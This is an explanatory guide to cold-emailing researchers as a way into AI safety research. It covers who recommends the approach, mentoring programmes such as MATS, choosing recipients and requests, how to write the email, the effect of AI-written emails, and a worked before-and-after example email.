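# Cold-emailing researchers as a way into AI safety research

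## What the advice is and why newcomers are given it

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers experiment on existing models, testing whether a model can do dangerous things or trying to work out what happens inside it when it produces an answer. Others work on the mathematics of systems that nobody has built yet, or study laws and institutions. They work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and until recently there were very few of them. *AI safety technical research*, a career review from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The estimate is rough, with a range of 76 to 536.

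Newcomers to AI safety research mostly learn from online courses and their own projects. Eventually they want feedback from someone experienced, and advisers often tell them to email such a person directly. An email to someone the sender has never been in contact with is called a cold email. In a warm introduction, by contrast, someone both people know puts them in touch.

People send cold emails to ask for different things. The smallest request is for an answer to a question about a paper. Some people want feedback on a project idea or a draft, or a research position, perhaps as an assistant in a university group. The largest request is for a mentor, a more experienced researcher who regularly advises a newcomer on a project. Answering a question may take the recipient ten minutes, while mentoring can take an hour a week for months.

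### Who gives the advice

The 80,000 Hours career review, written around 2023 and revised since, recommends writing to researchers to get research experience before a PhD. Students can ask whether they may work with someone, and the review suggests that those at a top university start with researchers there. Although professors already get many emails, the review still advises students to contact them eventually, because applicants for machine learning PhDs need references, which probably have to come from academics in the field.

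Matt Beard, an advisor at 80,000 Hours, wrote a crash course in 2026 on getting into AI safety within about three months. Its list of ways to start talking to people in the field ends with "well-designed cold emails", after local meetups, talks, online communities and coffee with friends of friends.

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advised people entering mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of AI models) to approach possible mentors on their own initiative. He suggested a warm introduction if they could get one and a cold email if they couldn't. He receives many such emails himself and thinks a lot of them are ineffective, a complaint no other recommendation here includes.

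Stephen Casper wrote for undergraduates in particular. He was a PhD student at MIT working on technical AI safety when Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students find useful thesis topics, interviewed him about early research careers. He calls cold emailing people for a conversation "great", but warns that well-known researchers will rarely reply.

The plainest version of the advice is in *Where can I find mentorship and advice for becoming a researcher?*, an answer on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers. It says that one way to find mentors is "to simply write to known researchers with specific ...". It adds that not everyone has time to reply, but those who do can often point the sender in the right direction. Its recommendation to book career calls with an organisation called AI Safety Support is out of date.

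AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, especially those with no connections in the field. It offered career coaching, a newsletter, free health coaching and a Slack workspace for alignment researchers, and it handled money for small projects that had no legal entity of their own. It had received $425,000 from three funders by July 2022, according to figures in *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A year later, Hepburn (2023) announced an "indefinite pause" in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, explaining in the comments that the money had run out while the organisation waited for a funder's decision, and that burnout had contributed. The Australian charity behind it went on supporting other projects, but newcomers can't count on it for career coaching.

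Linsefors maintained the organisation's directory of the field, *Lots of Links*, until at least December 2024, after the coaching had ended. On contacting researchers, the directory mostly links to a guide on how to email a potential PhD adviser and a list of AI safety professionals, mostly academics, among whom a student might find an adviser. The list deliberately leaves out many other academics and independent researchers interested in safety, but readers can get in touch for more names. For general guidance, the directory now refers newcomers to AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group.

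So the advice has respectable backing from people who have advised or supervised newcomers, or were recently newcomers themselves. They base it on experience. Beard has spoken with hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk, and reports that almost all of those who found work in AI safety had followed the steps in the crash course, which include talking to people. The number who followed the same steps without success matters just as much, but Beard doesn't give it.

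### What a mentor does

Newcomers are advised to email researchers they don't know largely because a good mentor is valuable. Nanda's explanation starts with how long it takes to discover a mistake. A bug in an experiment shows up in minutes or hours, but it may take weeks to notice a badly chosen priority and months to learn whether a research idea was any good. Someone working alone therefore gets plenty of practice at coding but very little at judgement, because each lesson in judgement takes most of a project.

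A mentor can supply some of the judgement that a newcomer hasn't yet developed. At first, the mentor often provides the research idea, so that the newcomer can practise carrying out a project before having to come up with one. Later, the mentor helps choose the next experiment and pushes for a change of direction when the current one has stalled, which people find hard to do with their own projects. Mentors also know the literature, so they can say which methods a new result has to beat, or whether someone has already published it.

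A mentor can also challenge the newcomer's results. In interpretability it is easy to find a pattern that looks like an explanation and isn't one, and someone who has spent a month on it is badly placed to notice. An experienced outsider can ask what else would produce the same graph. Nanda's list also includes teaching skills the newcomer had not recognized as skills, help with presenting the work, and the motivation of having to show someone something every week. Afterwards, the mentor can give a reference, which is most useful when the mentor knows the people who are hiring.

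Nanda also suggests a way for newcomers to learn a mentor's judgement instead of just relying on it. Before each meeting, the newcomer writes down their questions and predicts the mentor's answers. When a prediction is wrong, the two discuss why. A few months of this should give the newcomer far more feedback on their research taste than spending the same time on a single project.

It is harder to say how much difference all this makes. When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly check-in helped. MATS, a mentoring programme described below, surveyed participants in its winter 2023–24 round. They rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% named it the most valuable part of the programme. However, these participants had already won a place, and their ratings measure satisfaction more than progress.

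Mentorship also varies in quality. Casper thinks the best kind, in which a researcher brings the newcomer onto a project that the researcher is actively working on and cares about, is also the rarest. More often, a newcomer finds someone who meets with them occasionally and gives advice but isn't much invested in the outcome. Nanda adds that many mentors are not great researchers themselves, or have taste that fits a different field. A newcomer who copies a mentor's judgement as closely as Nanda recommends needs some reason to trust it.

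### Why one conversation can count in hiring

Beard's second argument is about jobs and rests on the view that labour markets are "shockingly inefficient". An organisation that receives thousands of CVs can't read them all with care, and even after an interview and a trial task it may not know whether a candidate is right. A referral from someone it trusts saves much of that work. An employer learns even from a remark like "we had a good chat at an event" that the candidate is thoughtful and has what Beard calls context, meaning a grasp of the main problems in AI safety and of how the organisation hopes to solve them.

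Nanda makes a similar point about hiring managers. They have to choose with little information, and every applicant wants to look like the right choice, so the useful evidence is whatever is hard to fake. Finished research is the best evidence of this kind. But some qualities, such as conscientiousness, barely show in an interview, and a manager can learn more about them from a strong reference by someone they trust.

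80,000 Hours, for example, had begun building better tools for its job board when someone in its network recommended talking to a man named Luca, who had built a careers platform for AI safety on his own initiative. The organisation liked what it saw, put him through a multi-stage assessment and then made him an offer. The recommendation, which he owed to having built the platform, got him into the process, but he still had to pass the assessment.

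Personal contact probably matters more in policy work. Beard says Washington runs on relationships of trust, and that being known to a small group of people who will vouch for you can be enough. Beard mentions contacting experts on a topic you are researching as a way to become known.

Beard adds, however, that personal contact is not a requirement. Lots of people get jobs from cold applications, and many AI safety organisations run several rounds with paid, anonymously graded trial tasks specifically to find good candidates whom nobody there has heard of. Beard doesn't say how many people are hired through contacts or cold applications, so the size of the advantage from personal contact remains a matter of opinion.

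The argument is about conversations and referrals, and a cold email leads to a referral only if the recipient replies, the reply leads to a conversation or some shared work, and the recipient is impressed enough to mention the sender to someone else. A warm introduction skips the first step, which is a good reason for Nanda to prefer it. But people who know nobody in the field often have to choose between a cold email and no contact at all.

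### Mentoring programmes, the main alternative

The other common way to get a mentor is to apply to a mentoring programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors for some weeks or months. For its *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI how people could best build their skills. The suggestions that came up repeatedly were all courses or fellowships. BlueDot's courses were suggested most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS.

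MATS, based in Berkeley and London, is the programme that comes up most often in advice about technical research. In autumn 2026 its fellows worked full time for ten weeks on a research project. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, they could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, help from a research manager, and the chance to apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied for the extension got it.

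It is hard to get into MATS, which says it usually accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Before the summer 2026 program began, MATS's *Summer 2026* described the cohort as its largest yet, with places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors to advise them. The figures below, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, show what happened to the applicants.

| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
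|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor group's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the applicants were eliminated before any mentor reviewed them for a place. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable applications, and then language models scored the rest against set criteria to decide who went forward. A cold email at least reaches the inbox of the person it is meant for, even if that person never reads it.

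Competition has grown quickly. The applicant pool grew by about 70% from the previous cohort, which drew 1,296 completed applications according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The number of places is also growing, as MATS began moving to three cohorts a year in 2026.

Participants in the summer 2027 MATS programme, which opens for applications on 17 December 2026, receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Because the programme accepts roughly one applicant in twenty, many of its alumni would have entered the field anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the programme added.

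The MATS programme normally expects 40 hours a week, mostly in person, which rules out many people with a job or a degree to finish. It also runs on fixed dates, whereas a newcomer can send a cold email at any time and ask for as little as half an hour. Newcomers can do both, and a cold email may help with the application. MATS asks applicants for two references and evidence of research ability, and someone who has no referees yet may have to find the first one by writing to a stranger. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

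## Choosing whom to write to and what to ask for

Well-known researchers get more email than they can answer, so a sender has to consider how much time the recipient has and how much the request would take. Neel Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that he looks at a new email briefly, and if he can answer it within a minute, there is a decent chance he will. For anything longer he has "a pretty high bar". He has mentored about 50 people in four years, but people who email him asking for mentorship get a standard reply telling them to apply to MATS, where he does most of his mentoring.

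Researchers set a high bar for calls and mentoring because both take much more time than a short reply. Suppose a researcher gets 20 emails a day from strangers. Answering each one in a minute would take 20 minutes, while a 30-minute call with each sender would take 10 hours. Mentoring would take even more time because the weekly meetings add up. If the researcher took on one of the 20 every working day and met each newcomer for an hour a week, after eight weeks they would have 40 newcomers and 40 hours of meetings a week.

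Jacob Andreas, who works on language models at MIT, writes on his *Contact info* page that during the peak of admissions season he often gets five or more emails a day from prospective students hoping to talk. If he replied to all of them, he would have no time for the research that makes people want to work with him.

Senior researchers are short of time across the field as well. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and concluded that technical organisations badly lack senior people who can supervise others. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. This was a synthesis of impressions, and MATS, which trains newcomers, has an interest in the subject. Still, an organisation that struggles to supervise its own junior staff probably has little time for strangers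 who write to it.

### Junior and senior recipients

Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email someone else. Newcomers tend to write to whoever comes to mind first, such as the head of a team they want to join or a prominent professor. These people get the most email and have the least time, which would explain why, as Casper warns, well-known researchers rarely reply.

A paper's author list is a good place to look for alternatives. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last author is usually the senior person who supervised it. Nanda recommends writing to first authors because they are more likely to have time. They are probably also the better choice for a detailed question, since they usually ran the experiments and remember what went wrong.

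He also suggests people who have recently joined his team, or who wrote a good paper with him during MATS. They still have a lot to teach someone new to the field, and may have time to mentor a project. One new team member, Josh Engels, told him in 2025 that he would be happy to get more cold emails. Zershaaneh, who collected networking tips from the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, reports that people one or two steps ahead of the sender are often easier to get a meeting with and well placed to help with the next step.

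Even junior researchers may have enough experience to mentor a newcomer. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with researchers, typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS participant. A programme that depends on mentoring therefore considers such people experienced enough, though this doesn't prove that they are good mentors. They still have much more experience than a newcomer who has never finished a project.

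Junior researchers can run out of time too, especially if everyone follows Nanda's advice. On *Mentoring*, a page on Stanford's AI site, a researcher who enjoys mentoring students warns that they don't have time to support everyone who writes and would rather not mentor badly. Senders can't tell who is busy this month. *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* (Nanda and Jemima Jones, 2025), a guide for people attending effective altruism conferences, recommends contacting people with a range of busyness levels and letting them decide for themselves. When someone declines, Zershaaneh's advisers suggest asking who else would be useful to talk to, which may lead to a warm introduction.

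Senior people are also worth writing to, because PhD applicants need references from professors and the professor usually decides who may join the group. The 80,000 Hours career review advises students to look for someone who supervises well and has time for them, not necessarily the most famous professor, and says it helps a lot if that person regularly publishes at top conferences.

For jobs in AI safety, a professor's reference may count for less. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed put little weight on generic academic recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trust a reference from a safety researcher whose standards they know much more. So a student applying for PhDs has more reason to approach professors than an engineer seeking a job at a safety nonprofit does. Junior contacts may also become senior quite soon. Casper was a PhD student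 when he gave his advice to undergraduates, and is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School.

### What to ask for

The table below ranks common requests by how much of the recipient's time they take. The times are rough estimates, except the range for mentorship, which reflects what MATS and SPAR expect of their mentors. A work sample is something the sender has made that shows ability, such as code, a blog post or a replication (a repeat of a published experiment to see whether the result holds).

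| Request | Cost to the recipient | What the sender should have first |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a specific question | 1–10 minutes | A question that the paper doesn't answer |
| Feedback on a work sample | 10–30 minutes | Something finished and quick to read |
| A chat about extending a paper | 30–60 minutes | An idea, ideally with a first result |
| A research position | Weekly supervision for months, and often a salary | Evidence of ability and enough free time |
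| Mentorship | 1–10 hours a week for about three months | Some earlier contact |

A research position can take as much supervision as mentorship, but it ranks lower because an assistant usually works on something the group wants done, so the supervisor gets more back. The time needed differs greatly between the top and bottom of the table. A SPAR mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week spends about 26 hours over three months, more than 1,500 times as long as Nanda spends on a one-minute answer.

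A good question can also show ability. Nanda notices when someone asks an unusual and reasonable question about his work. The question can also be about the sender's own plans. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone planning to spend more than about 100 hours on replications should first get feedback on which papers to choose, perhaps from a lab they would like to work for. The recipient can answer in one line, which may save the sender weeks. The same review recommends asking a potential supervisor's current and former students frank questions before accepting a PhD place.

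Advice is also easier to give when the person asking has a decision to make. As an undergraduate at Durham, Jones was planning to study in China when she contacted an expert on covid and China at her first conference. She applied to Taiwan instead because of what the expert told her, and China stayed closed that year.

The sender can make a larger request easier to grant by doing some of the work in advance. In the comments on *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, one reader describes a student who wanted to interview a writer. The student drafted the whole interview, including the answers, from what the writer had already published, and asked her to correct the draft if she had no time to write her own answers. She was delighted, largely because it was easy to say yes. Another commenter tells experts that even naming some relevant authors would help.

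A chat about extending a paper takes longer, but the recipient already cares about the subject. Casper finds that people are often happy to talk about their work and what should come next. Nanda is willing to help, when he has time, if someone proposes a good extension to one of his papers. Eugene Vinitsky, a machine learning researcher who encourages everyone to send more cold emails, mostly writes his own to understand a paper better or get a project started. He says that less established senders should be more specific, so an unknown student needs a particular experiment to discuss, while a professor can propose a vague conversation about a topic. He also warns against describing a plan to build on someone's work without intending to carry it out, which he considers manipulative.

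Nanda advises people who want a mentor to start small. He recommends against asking a stranger to become an official mentor, because that is a big commitment to someone the recipient knows nothing about. A newcomer can instead ask for a chat about a paper or comments on some project ideas, which may turn into mentoring if it goes well. This lets both sides find out with little effort whether they want to continue. Nobody seems to have counted how often these exchanges lead to mentoring, so the first request should be worth making even if nothing follows. It should also be sincere, since a recipient who agreed to answer a quick question may be annoyed to learn that it was the first step of a plan.

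Another approach is to offer help. For *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, Woods and Barnett (2023) asked ten AI safety researchers about the best and worst parts of their jobs. Alex Turner disliked unimportant emails and meetings, William Saunders enjoyed prioritising ideas less than generating them, and Scott Emmons complained about details such as the font sizes on figures. One commenter suggested that newcomers offer to take over a disliked task that they know they can do well. If the researcher agreed, the newcomer would save them time and see their work up close.

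This is probably harder than it sounds. The commenter admits that a researcher may not want to change their workflow for someone new. Few people would let a stranger into their inbox, and choosing between research ideas takes judgement that newcomers lack. Formatting figures is more realistic, but AI tools can now do much of it. An offer that needs no trust or training, such as a fix for a bug in the researcher's public code, has a better chance. The general networking guide by 80,000 Hours, *How to network towards a more fulfilling career*, recommends an even smaller gesture, the "five-minute favour", for example an introduction or a book recommendation.

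### Undergraduates looking for a research position

Undergraduates often want a research position because they hope to do a PhD. 80,000 Hours thinks a competitive applicant to a machine learning PhD probably needs something like one first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference, and references. (A workshop is a smaller event, usually attached to a conference, with a lower bar for papers.) All three are hard to get without joining somebody's research.

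Researchers' own websites support the review's advice to start at one's own university. In *Email README*, Matt Deitke wrote that he got too many emails to answer them all, but that he was excited to mentor a handful of University of Washington undergraduates who could put substantial time into research each week. The TSG Lab, an Oxford group working on technical safety and governance, has separate instructions for current Oxford students, whom it asks to write from their university address.

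A student whose university has no AI safety group can still start locally. Casper points out that a project can provide valuable experience without involving AI safety. Nanda adds that some PhD students may be interested in interpretability even if no professor there works on it.

Undergraduates may want to check first whether the university runs a research scheme for them. At Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, most undergraduates join through organised programmes such as CURIS, and an email may lead back to one of them. 80,000 Hours also lists internships elsewhere, including RISS at Carnegie Mellon and UROP at Imperial College London. There are also internships specifically in AI safety, such as those at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, but according to the review, they may be harder to publish from and may offer more limited mentorship. LASR Labs, whose participants write an AI safety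 paper during the programme, has accepted current undergraduates.

Students can try writing to PhD students and postdocs first, since they can be more responsive than professors. They may also know which projects need help, and can tell their supervisor about a good student. The student should still make sure the professor sees some of the work, since the professor may later write the reference.

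80,000 Hours recommends that students who approach a professor directly get an introduction, perhaps from another professor who has taught them. A lecturer who remembers a student's good coursework can vouch for them. Student groups sometimes have contacts too. DAISI's *ai safety project support*, a guide from a student group in Durham, offers introductions to professionals in the field and advice on choosing a research question.

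Students can also apply for their own funding and tell potential supervisors once they have it. The supervisor then doesn't have to pay them a salary, but still has to find the time to supervise them. The Future of Life Institute runs PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in AI existential safety, and keeps a public list of faculty members to help applicants find a mentor.

Because all this takes a while, Casper tells students to start planning their summer in November, when they should be looking for opportunities and talking to professors. A student who waits until spring may find that the funding deadlines have passed and the available supervisors have agreed to take someone else. Those who can't find a place during their degree may need to spend a year or two as a research assistant before a PhD, and 80,000 Hours notes that these jobs are competitive too.

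### When not to write

A researcher doesn't need to be emailed a question they have already answered publicly. Nanda and Jones consider a conversation poorly used if the expert ends up telling the other person to read a blog post. They suggest reading what the recipient has written on the subject and explaining what remains unclear. Language models can help with the search. Nanda recommended them in 2025 for finding relevant papers and testing one's understanding of them, and the models have improved a lot since.

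The TSG Lab's contact page also asks people to write only with specific questions that its website doesn't answer. Anyone with a general enquiry must find a sentence about Claude Shannon's unicycles on Wikipedia and paste it into the subject line to show that they read the instructions.

Broad career questions are usually better suited to an advisory service than to a researcher. *Advisors*, a directory updated in March 2026, lists organisations that offer free guidance calls about contributing to AI safety, including AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours, though 80,000 Hours doesn't accept everyone.

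Some researchers hold open office hours, regular times when anyone may book a conversation. Esra'a Saleh keeps a list of these researchers, mostly in machine learning and theoretical computer science rather than AI safety. Several offer an hour or two a week, and some reserve the time for students from underrepresented groups. David Quarel takes bookings for video calls or for in-person meetings at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace for safety researchers. Booking a slot is better than asking for a call by email, because the researcher has already set aside the time.

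Others want people to use a form. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs an AI alignment group at MIT, asks prospective PhD students not to email him because he can't reliably respond fairly. He reviews a form instead, and typically can't meet applicants outside the admissions process. Andreas says correspondence outside the official process won't affect his admissions decisions, so emailing him doesn't improve an applicant's chances.

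Newcomers can also apply to work with people who would be hard to reach by email. SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI systems led by Yiyou Sun and Dawn Song, a well-known Berkeley professor. For a newcomer who wants to work with Song, applying to a project like that makes more sense than cold-emailing her. Someone who only has a question about one of her papers can still email its first author.

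## Writing the email

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda advised writers to assume that the reader is busy and will stop at some unknown point in the email. So the strongest facts and the request should come early, with key phrases in bold, and the detail should go in a linked document.

Other people give different advice. The machine learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer (2023), in *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, allows three sentences: who the sender is, why they are writing to this person, and a request that takes 15 minutes or less. Benjamin Todd (2017), in *The best email scripts for cold-emailing*, collected much longer scripts for 80,000 Hours, mostly from business writers such as Ramit Sethi. They all describe what they like to receive or what has worked for them, and none reports testing one version of an email against another.

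### The subject line

The subject line should state the email's topic, since the recipient may see nothing else before deciding whether to open it. In *How to Email a Professor and Actually Get a Response*, a computer science professor recommends a plain label such as "PhD Admissions" followed by the name of the programme, and asks students not to fill the line with accomplishments. Undergraduates looking for a place in a lab can use "Undergraduate Research Position Inquiry", one of the suggestions in the University of Illinois' *Emailing Professors*. Someone asking about a paper can use "question" and the paper's topic.

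Some groups ask for particular words in the email, presumably to check that the sender has read the lab's contact page. Vinitsky's Emerge Lab wants "Ray Bradbury" in the subject line, according to its *prospective members* page, and the Oxford group asks for a sentence about unicycles.

### Who the sender is

Nanda wants to read the most impressive things about the sender in the first sentence or two, so he can prioritise quickly. He knows many people dislike boasting, so he suggests acknowledging that the recipient must get many such emails and then writing "to help you prioritise, here's some key info about me".

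He would rather hear what a sender has done, such as contributing a lot to a useful open-source library or helping with a paper in a particular way, than which lab they belong to. Beginners have less to offer, but Nanda and Jones accept a record of teaching oneself the field as evidence of conscientiousness. One of their sample messages comes from a software engineer with little machine learning experience who spent about two weeks learning about and using a small language model to make a former employer's system process requests 30% faster. The figures help the recipient judge how impressive the work was.

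The Princeton Correspondents on Undergraduate Research write in *Cracking Cold Emails* (2025) that a good cold email "isn't about proving how impressive you are" and should instead show real interest in the professor's work. Another computer scientist, in *how not to email prospective grad school advisors* (2020), tells students to leave out test scores, grades and lists of awards. Zershaaneh's advisers warn against treating a conversation as a sales pitch.

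Some of this disagreement is about what to list. Professors will see a PhD applicant's grades in the application anyway, whereas Nanda has only the email to go on. Listing one or two things the sender has made or done that are relevant to the request should satisfy him without annoying the others.

A line about the sender's background also helps the recipient answer at the right level. In the comments on *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, a reader recalls mentioning a PhD in physics when asking an expert on bird aerodynamics a question. The expert's reply relied on physics jargon and was very short and very useful.

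### Why this recipient

Schaeffer thinks people will feel a much stronger obligation to reply if he asks about a small but important detail that only they understand. If he emails someone for help understanding eigenvalues, a standard topic in linear algebra, he expects them to tell him to read Wikipedia.

Vinitsky ranks the emails he has received on much the same principle. The worst are generic, offer no connection or reason to help, and have almost no chance of a response. Good ones are specific enough to make the reader feel like one of the few people who could answer. The best also include a plan for work based on the recipient's research. Including a plan is risky because it may reveal that the sender has completely misunderstood the research. Vinitsky tells people not to worry much about this, since an unkind reaction is useful information about a possible collaborator.

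Flattery and repeating the recipient's own words don't make an email specific. The professor who recommends plain subject lines gets hundreds of emails from students, and many of them paste in lines from the latest abstract and say the work is exactly what they want to do. The professor either sends an equally generic reply to these emails or deletes them. The professor thinks looking at one or two recent papers is enough preparation, and that reading much more for every email is overdoing it.

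People who send the same question to several researchers should say so. One reader of the cold-messaging guidelines had received the same email as the guidelines' author, and thought it rude that the sender hadn't mentioned writing to others. If the recipients had known, they could have agreed on who would answer. Another reader wondered whether recipients who knew about each other would all leave the reply to someone else, which is a good reason to write to one person at a time.

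### The request and the link

The email should make one request that the recipient can find at a glance. Schaeffer keeps his requests small and concrete because he finds that people agree to them more readily and then tend to follow through.

A message can also contain too little. In *Advice for interacting with busy people*, a community organiser admits to putting off replies to "Hi. How are you?" until it is too late, because asking what the person wants would feel awkward. A commenter there needed 15 minutes with a busy supervisor but asked for one, to be polite. The problem remained unsolved, so the commenter had to come back and ended up taking more of the supervisor's time. Senders should therefore ask for as much time as the question needs.

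In an email to a researcher, a concrete question is a better choice than asking to "pick your brain." Nanda and Jones ask for at least one such question, which helps the recipient decide whether they are the right person and shows that the sender has already thought about the problem. Sethi considers "pick your brain" one of the best phrases for requesting advice because it flatters the recipient, but it leaves the recipient to work out what the sender needs to know. The phrase may work well in Sethi's script, which is for someone curious about consulting who wants to hear about a career in general. Zershaaneh links to both pieces of advice without mentioning that they conflict.

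A line such as "No need to respond if you're busy" is considerate, though busy people can usually protect their own time. Two graduate students once spent an hour and a half on a formal email proposing a project to a famous professor, who turned them down in about 15 seconds.

Anything longer than about a paragraph can go in a linked document. Nanda says he won't read a 3,000-word email, but a short blurb with a link lets him click through if he is interested. Someone with several questions can put them below the signature, so the recipient can see how much work they involve before agreeing to answer.

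Advice on attaching a CV depends on the recipient. The University of Illinois highly recommends it to undergraduates who want a research position. When MIT Communication Lab (2025) surveyed 24 people about cold messages, mostly in the aerospace industry, the one recruiter and the two managers favoured sending a CV. The seven graduate students didn't, and the 14 people in early or mid-career had no consensus. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a CV is useful to someone who can hire, and the first author of a paper usually can't.

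### Length

The instructions on length differ less than they seem to. Sethi's sample email is about 155 words, and a sample from Nanda and Jones, in which an undergraduate asks Nanda for a conversation, is about 135. Schaeffer's three sentences might come to 70.

The bigger difference is what the reader learns in the first two sentences. Nanda learns that the undergraduate replicated a paper and wrote about it, while the recipient of Sethi's message learns her name, where she went to university, and how she found the address.

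Nanda and Jones put their specific question at the end, which fits badly with the advice to make a quick question extremely prominent. A reader who stops halfway through never sees it. Putting the question in bold or in the subject line helps. Schaeffer's three-sentence form is the safest starting point for a simple question, because the order hardly matters in an email that short. A sender with a result to show can add a sentence or two about it.

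### Why a work sample says more than praise

Replicating a paper's main experiment is better evidence of the sender's ability than praising the paper, which someone can do without reading past the title. To replicate it, the sender has to understand the method, get it running, and deal with whatever goes wrong. The replication also gives the recipient evidence on whether the result holds, and they may learn something new from an extension, such as running the same test on a different model.

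The undergraduate in Nanda and Jones's example mentions negative results as well as positive ones. This is a good sign in a future researcher, since people who only want to impress tend to leave out what didn't work.

Published work also helps with people the sender never emails. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI organisations, who strongly emphasised working in public, whether by sharing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos or building useful tools. Employers need to know that applicants can do the work and are "proactive, energetic, and reasonable". The respondents were talking about hiring and weren't asked which emails they answer. But a sender who has published something can link to it in every email and application, so the effort isn't wasted if one researcher doesn't reply.

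### AI-written emails

Mentioning something specific about a researcher's work used to show that the sender had taken an interest in them. Nanda conceded in September 2025 that language models had made this weaker evidence. An Indiana University academic similarly writes in *Advice for Prospective Research Students* that generative AI makes it fairly easy to produce an email that even summarizes someone's work. Words like "respected" and "esteemed" don't help if nothing else in the email suggests familiarity with the researcher's work.

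Since then the problem has grown. In *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email* (October 2026), the professor Ran Blekhman reported regularly getting 20 emails a day from people who wanted to join his lab, almost all of them AI-generated. He invites cold emails on his website and recruited essentially every postdoc in the lab through them, but he "cannot bring [himself] to read" the AI-generated ones. He says many colleagues are also getting large numbers of them.

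Other recipients react similarly. *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI* says that requests for academic favours have begun to sound a bit "off" and that they leave the recipient uncomfortable. The recruiter in the MIT Communication Lab survey begged people not to send "the same boring ChatGPT message".

These complaints cover only the emails that recipients recognised as AI-written. Some of the emails they liked may also have been partly written with AI. Nobody seems to have counted how many more cold emails researchers now get, but applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). An email takes far less work than a grant application, so a similar rise in cold emails would not be surprising.

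People writing in a second language have a better reason than most to use a model. Academics in Pakistan told a columnist for The Express Tribune that students use AI partly to avoid grammatical errors, and some students said their professors had strongly encouraged it. The columnist thinks they should improve their English instead, but that won't help much with an email they need to send this week. A reasonable compromise is for senders to write the email themselves and ask a model only to point out mistakes. Recipients object most to text so heavily edited that they can't tell which ideas are the sender's.

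Work samples have also lost some of their value. In 2025, Nanda still thought that building on someone's research took a reasonable amount of effort and that people found it very flattering. But he also called coding one of the things language models do best, and they have since become much better at it. A tidy replication no longer proves that the sender can program, or even that they understood the experiment.

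A cold email that criticizes a paper can also create work for the recipient. In *Letter Mills*, Andreas Maier (2026) describes a researcher who gets a courteous email alleging a fundamental flaw in a newly published paper. The sender has added their own assumption about the data and used AI to derive elaborate mathematics from it. Another objection relies on public code that the researcher hasn't updated since first submitting the paper, and the sender hasn't checked whether that version produced the published results. The objections took little effort to make, but the researcher has to check them all. Maier is worried about people who want to publish critical comments in journals, but a newcomer's careless replication could have the same effect.

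A work sample is more convincing when the recipient can check it quickly. One graph and a handful of examples that the sender has personally read are probably more convincing than a large repository. It helps to say what the AI did and what the sender verified. If the result contradicts the paper, it is wiser to ask about it than to announce an error, because the most likely explanation is a mistake in the replication. The sender should also expect questions, which will be hard to answer if a model did all the thinking.

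### A worked example

Both emails below are invented. In the first, Priya, a software engineer, writes to Dr Hale, who leads a team that published a paper on detecting lies in language models.

> **Subject:** Opportunity
>
> Dear Dr Hale,
>
> I hope this email finds you well. My name is Priya and I am deeply passionate about AI safety. I have followed your esteemed team's groundbreaking work on lie detection with great admiration. I have worked in software for three years and recently completed an online course in interpretability, and I believe your guidance would be invaluable at this stage of my journey. Would you consider becoming my mentor? I would also love to pick your brain about careers and hear about any openings on your team. I have attached my CV, my transcript and five project ideas.
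>
> Best regards,
> Priya

The rewrite goes to Tomas, the paper's first author. The paper uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement is true.

> **Subject:** Question about your lie-detection paper: statements with "not"
>
> Hi Tomas,
>
> I'm a software engineer, and I **replicated the main experiment in your lie-detection paper** on a smaller open model. My probe told true statements from false ones 91% of the time, but only 58% of the time when they contained the word "not".
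>
> **Did you see a similar drop on the larger model?** A yes or no would already help me decide whether to spend next month on this.
>
> My graph, code and 20 of the errors are here (link). An AI assistant wrote most of the code; I read through the errors myself.
>
> No need to reply if you're busy.
>
> Priya

As the first author, Tomas may be able to answer from memory. Dr Hale would have had to deal with three requests, the largest for months of meetings. The rewrite doesn't mention mentoring. If Tomas is interested, Priya can ask for a call later, and if he only writes "yes", she has still learned something useful.

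"Opportunity" would fit almost any email, including spam, while the new subject line shows Tomas which paper the question is about. In the first version, Priya writes three sentences of greeting, enthusiasm and praise before she mentions any experience. In the new version, her job and the replication are both in the first sentence. The online course is left out because the replication is better evidence of what she learned from it.

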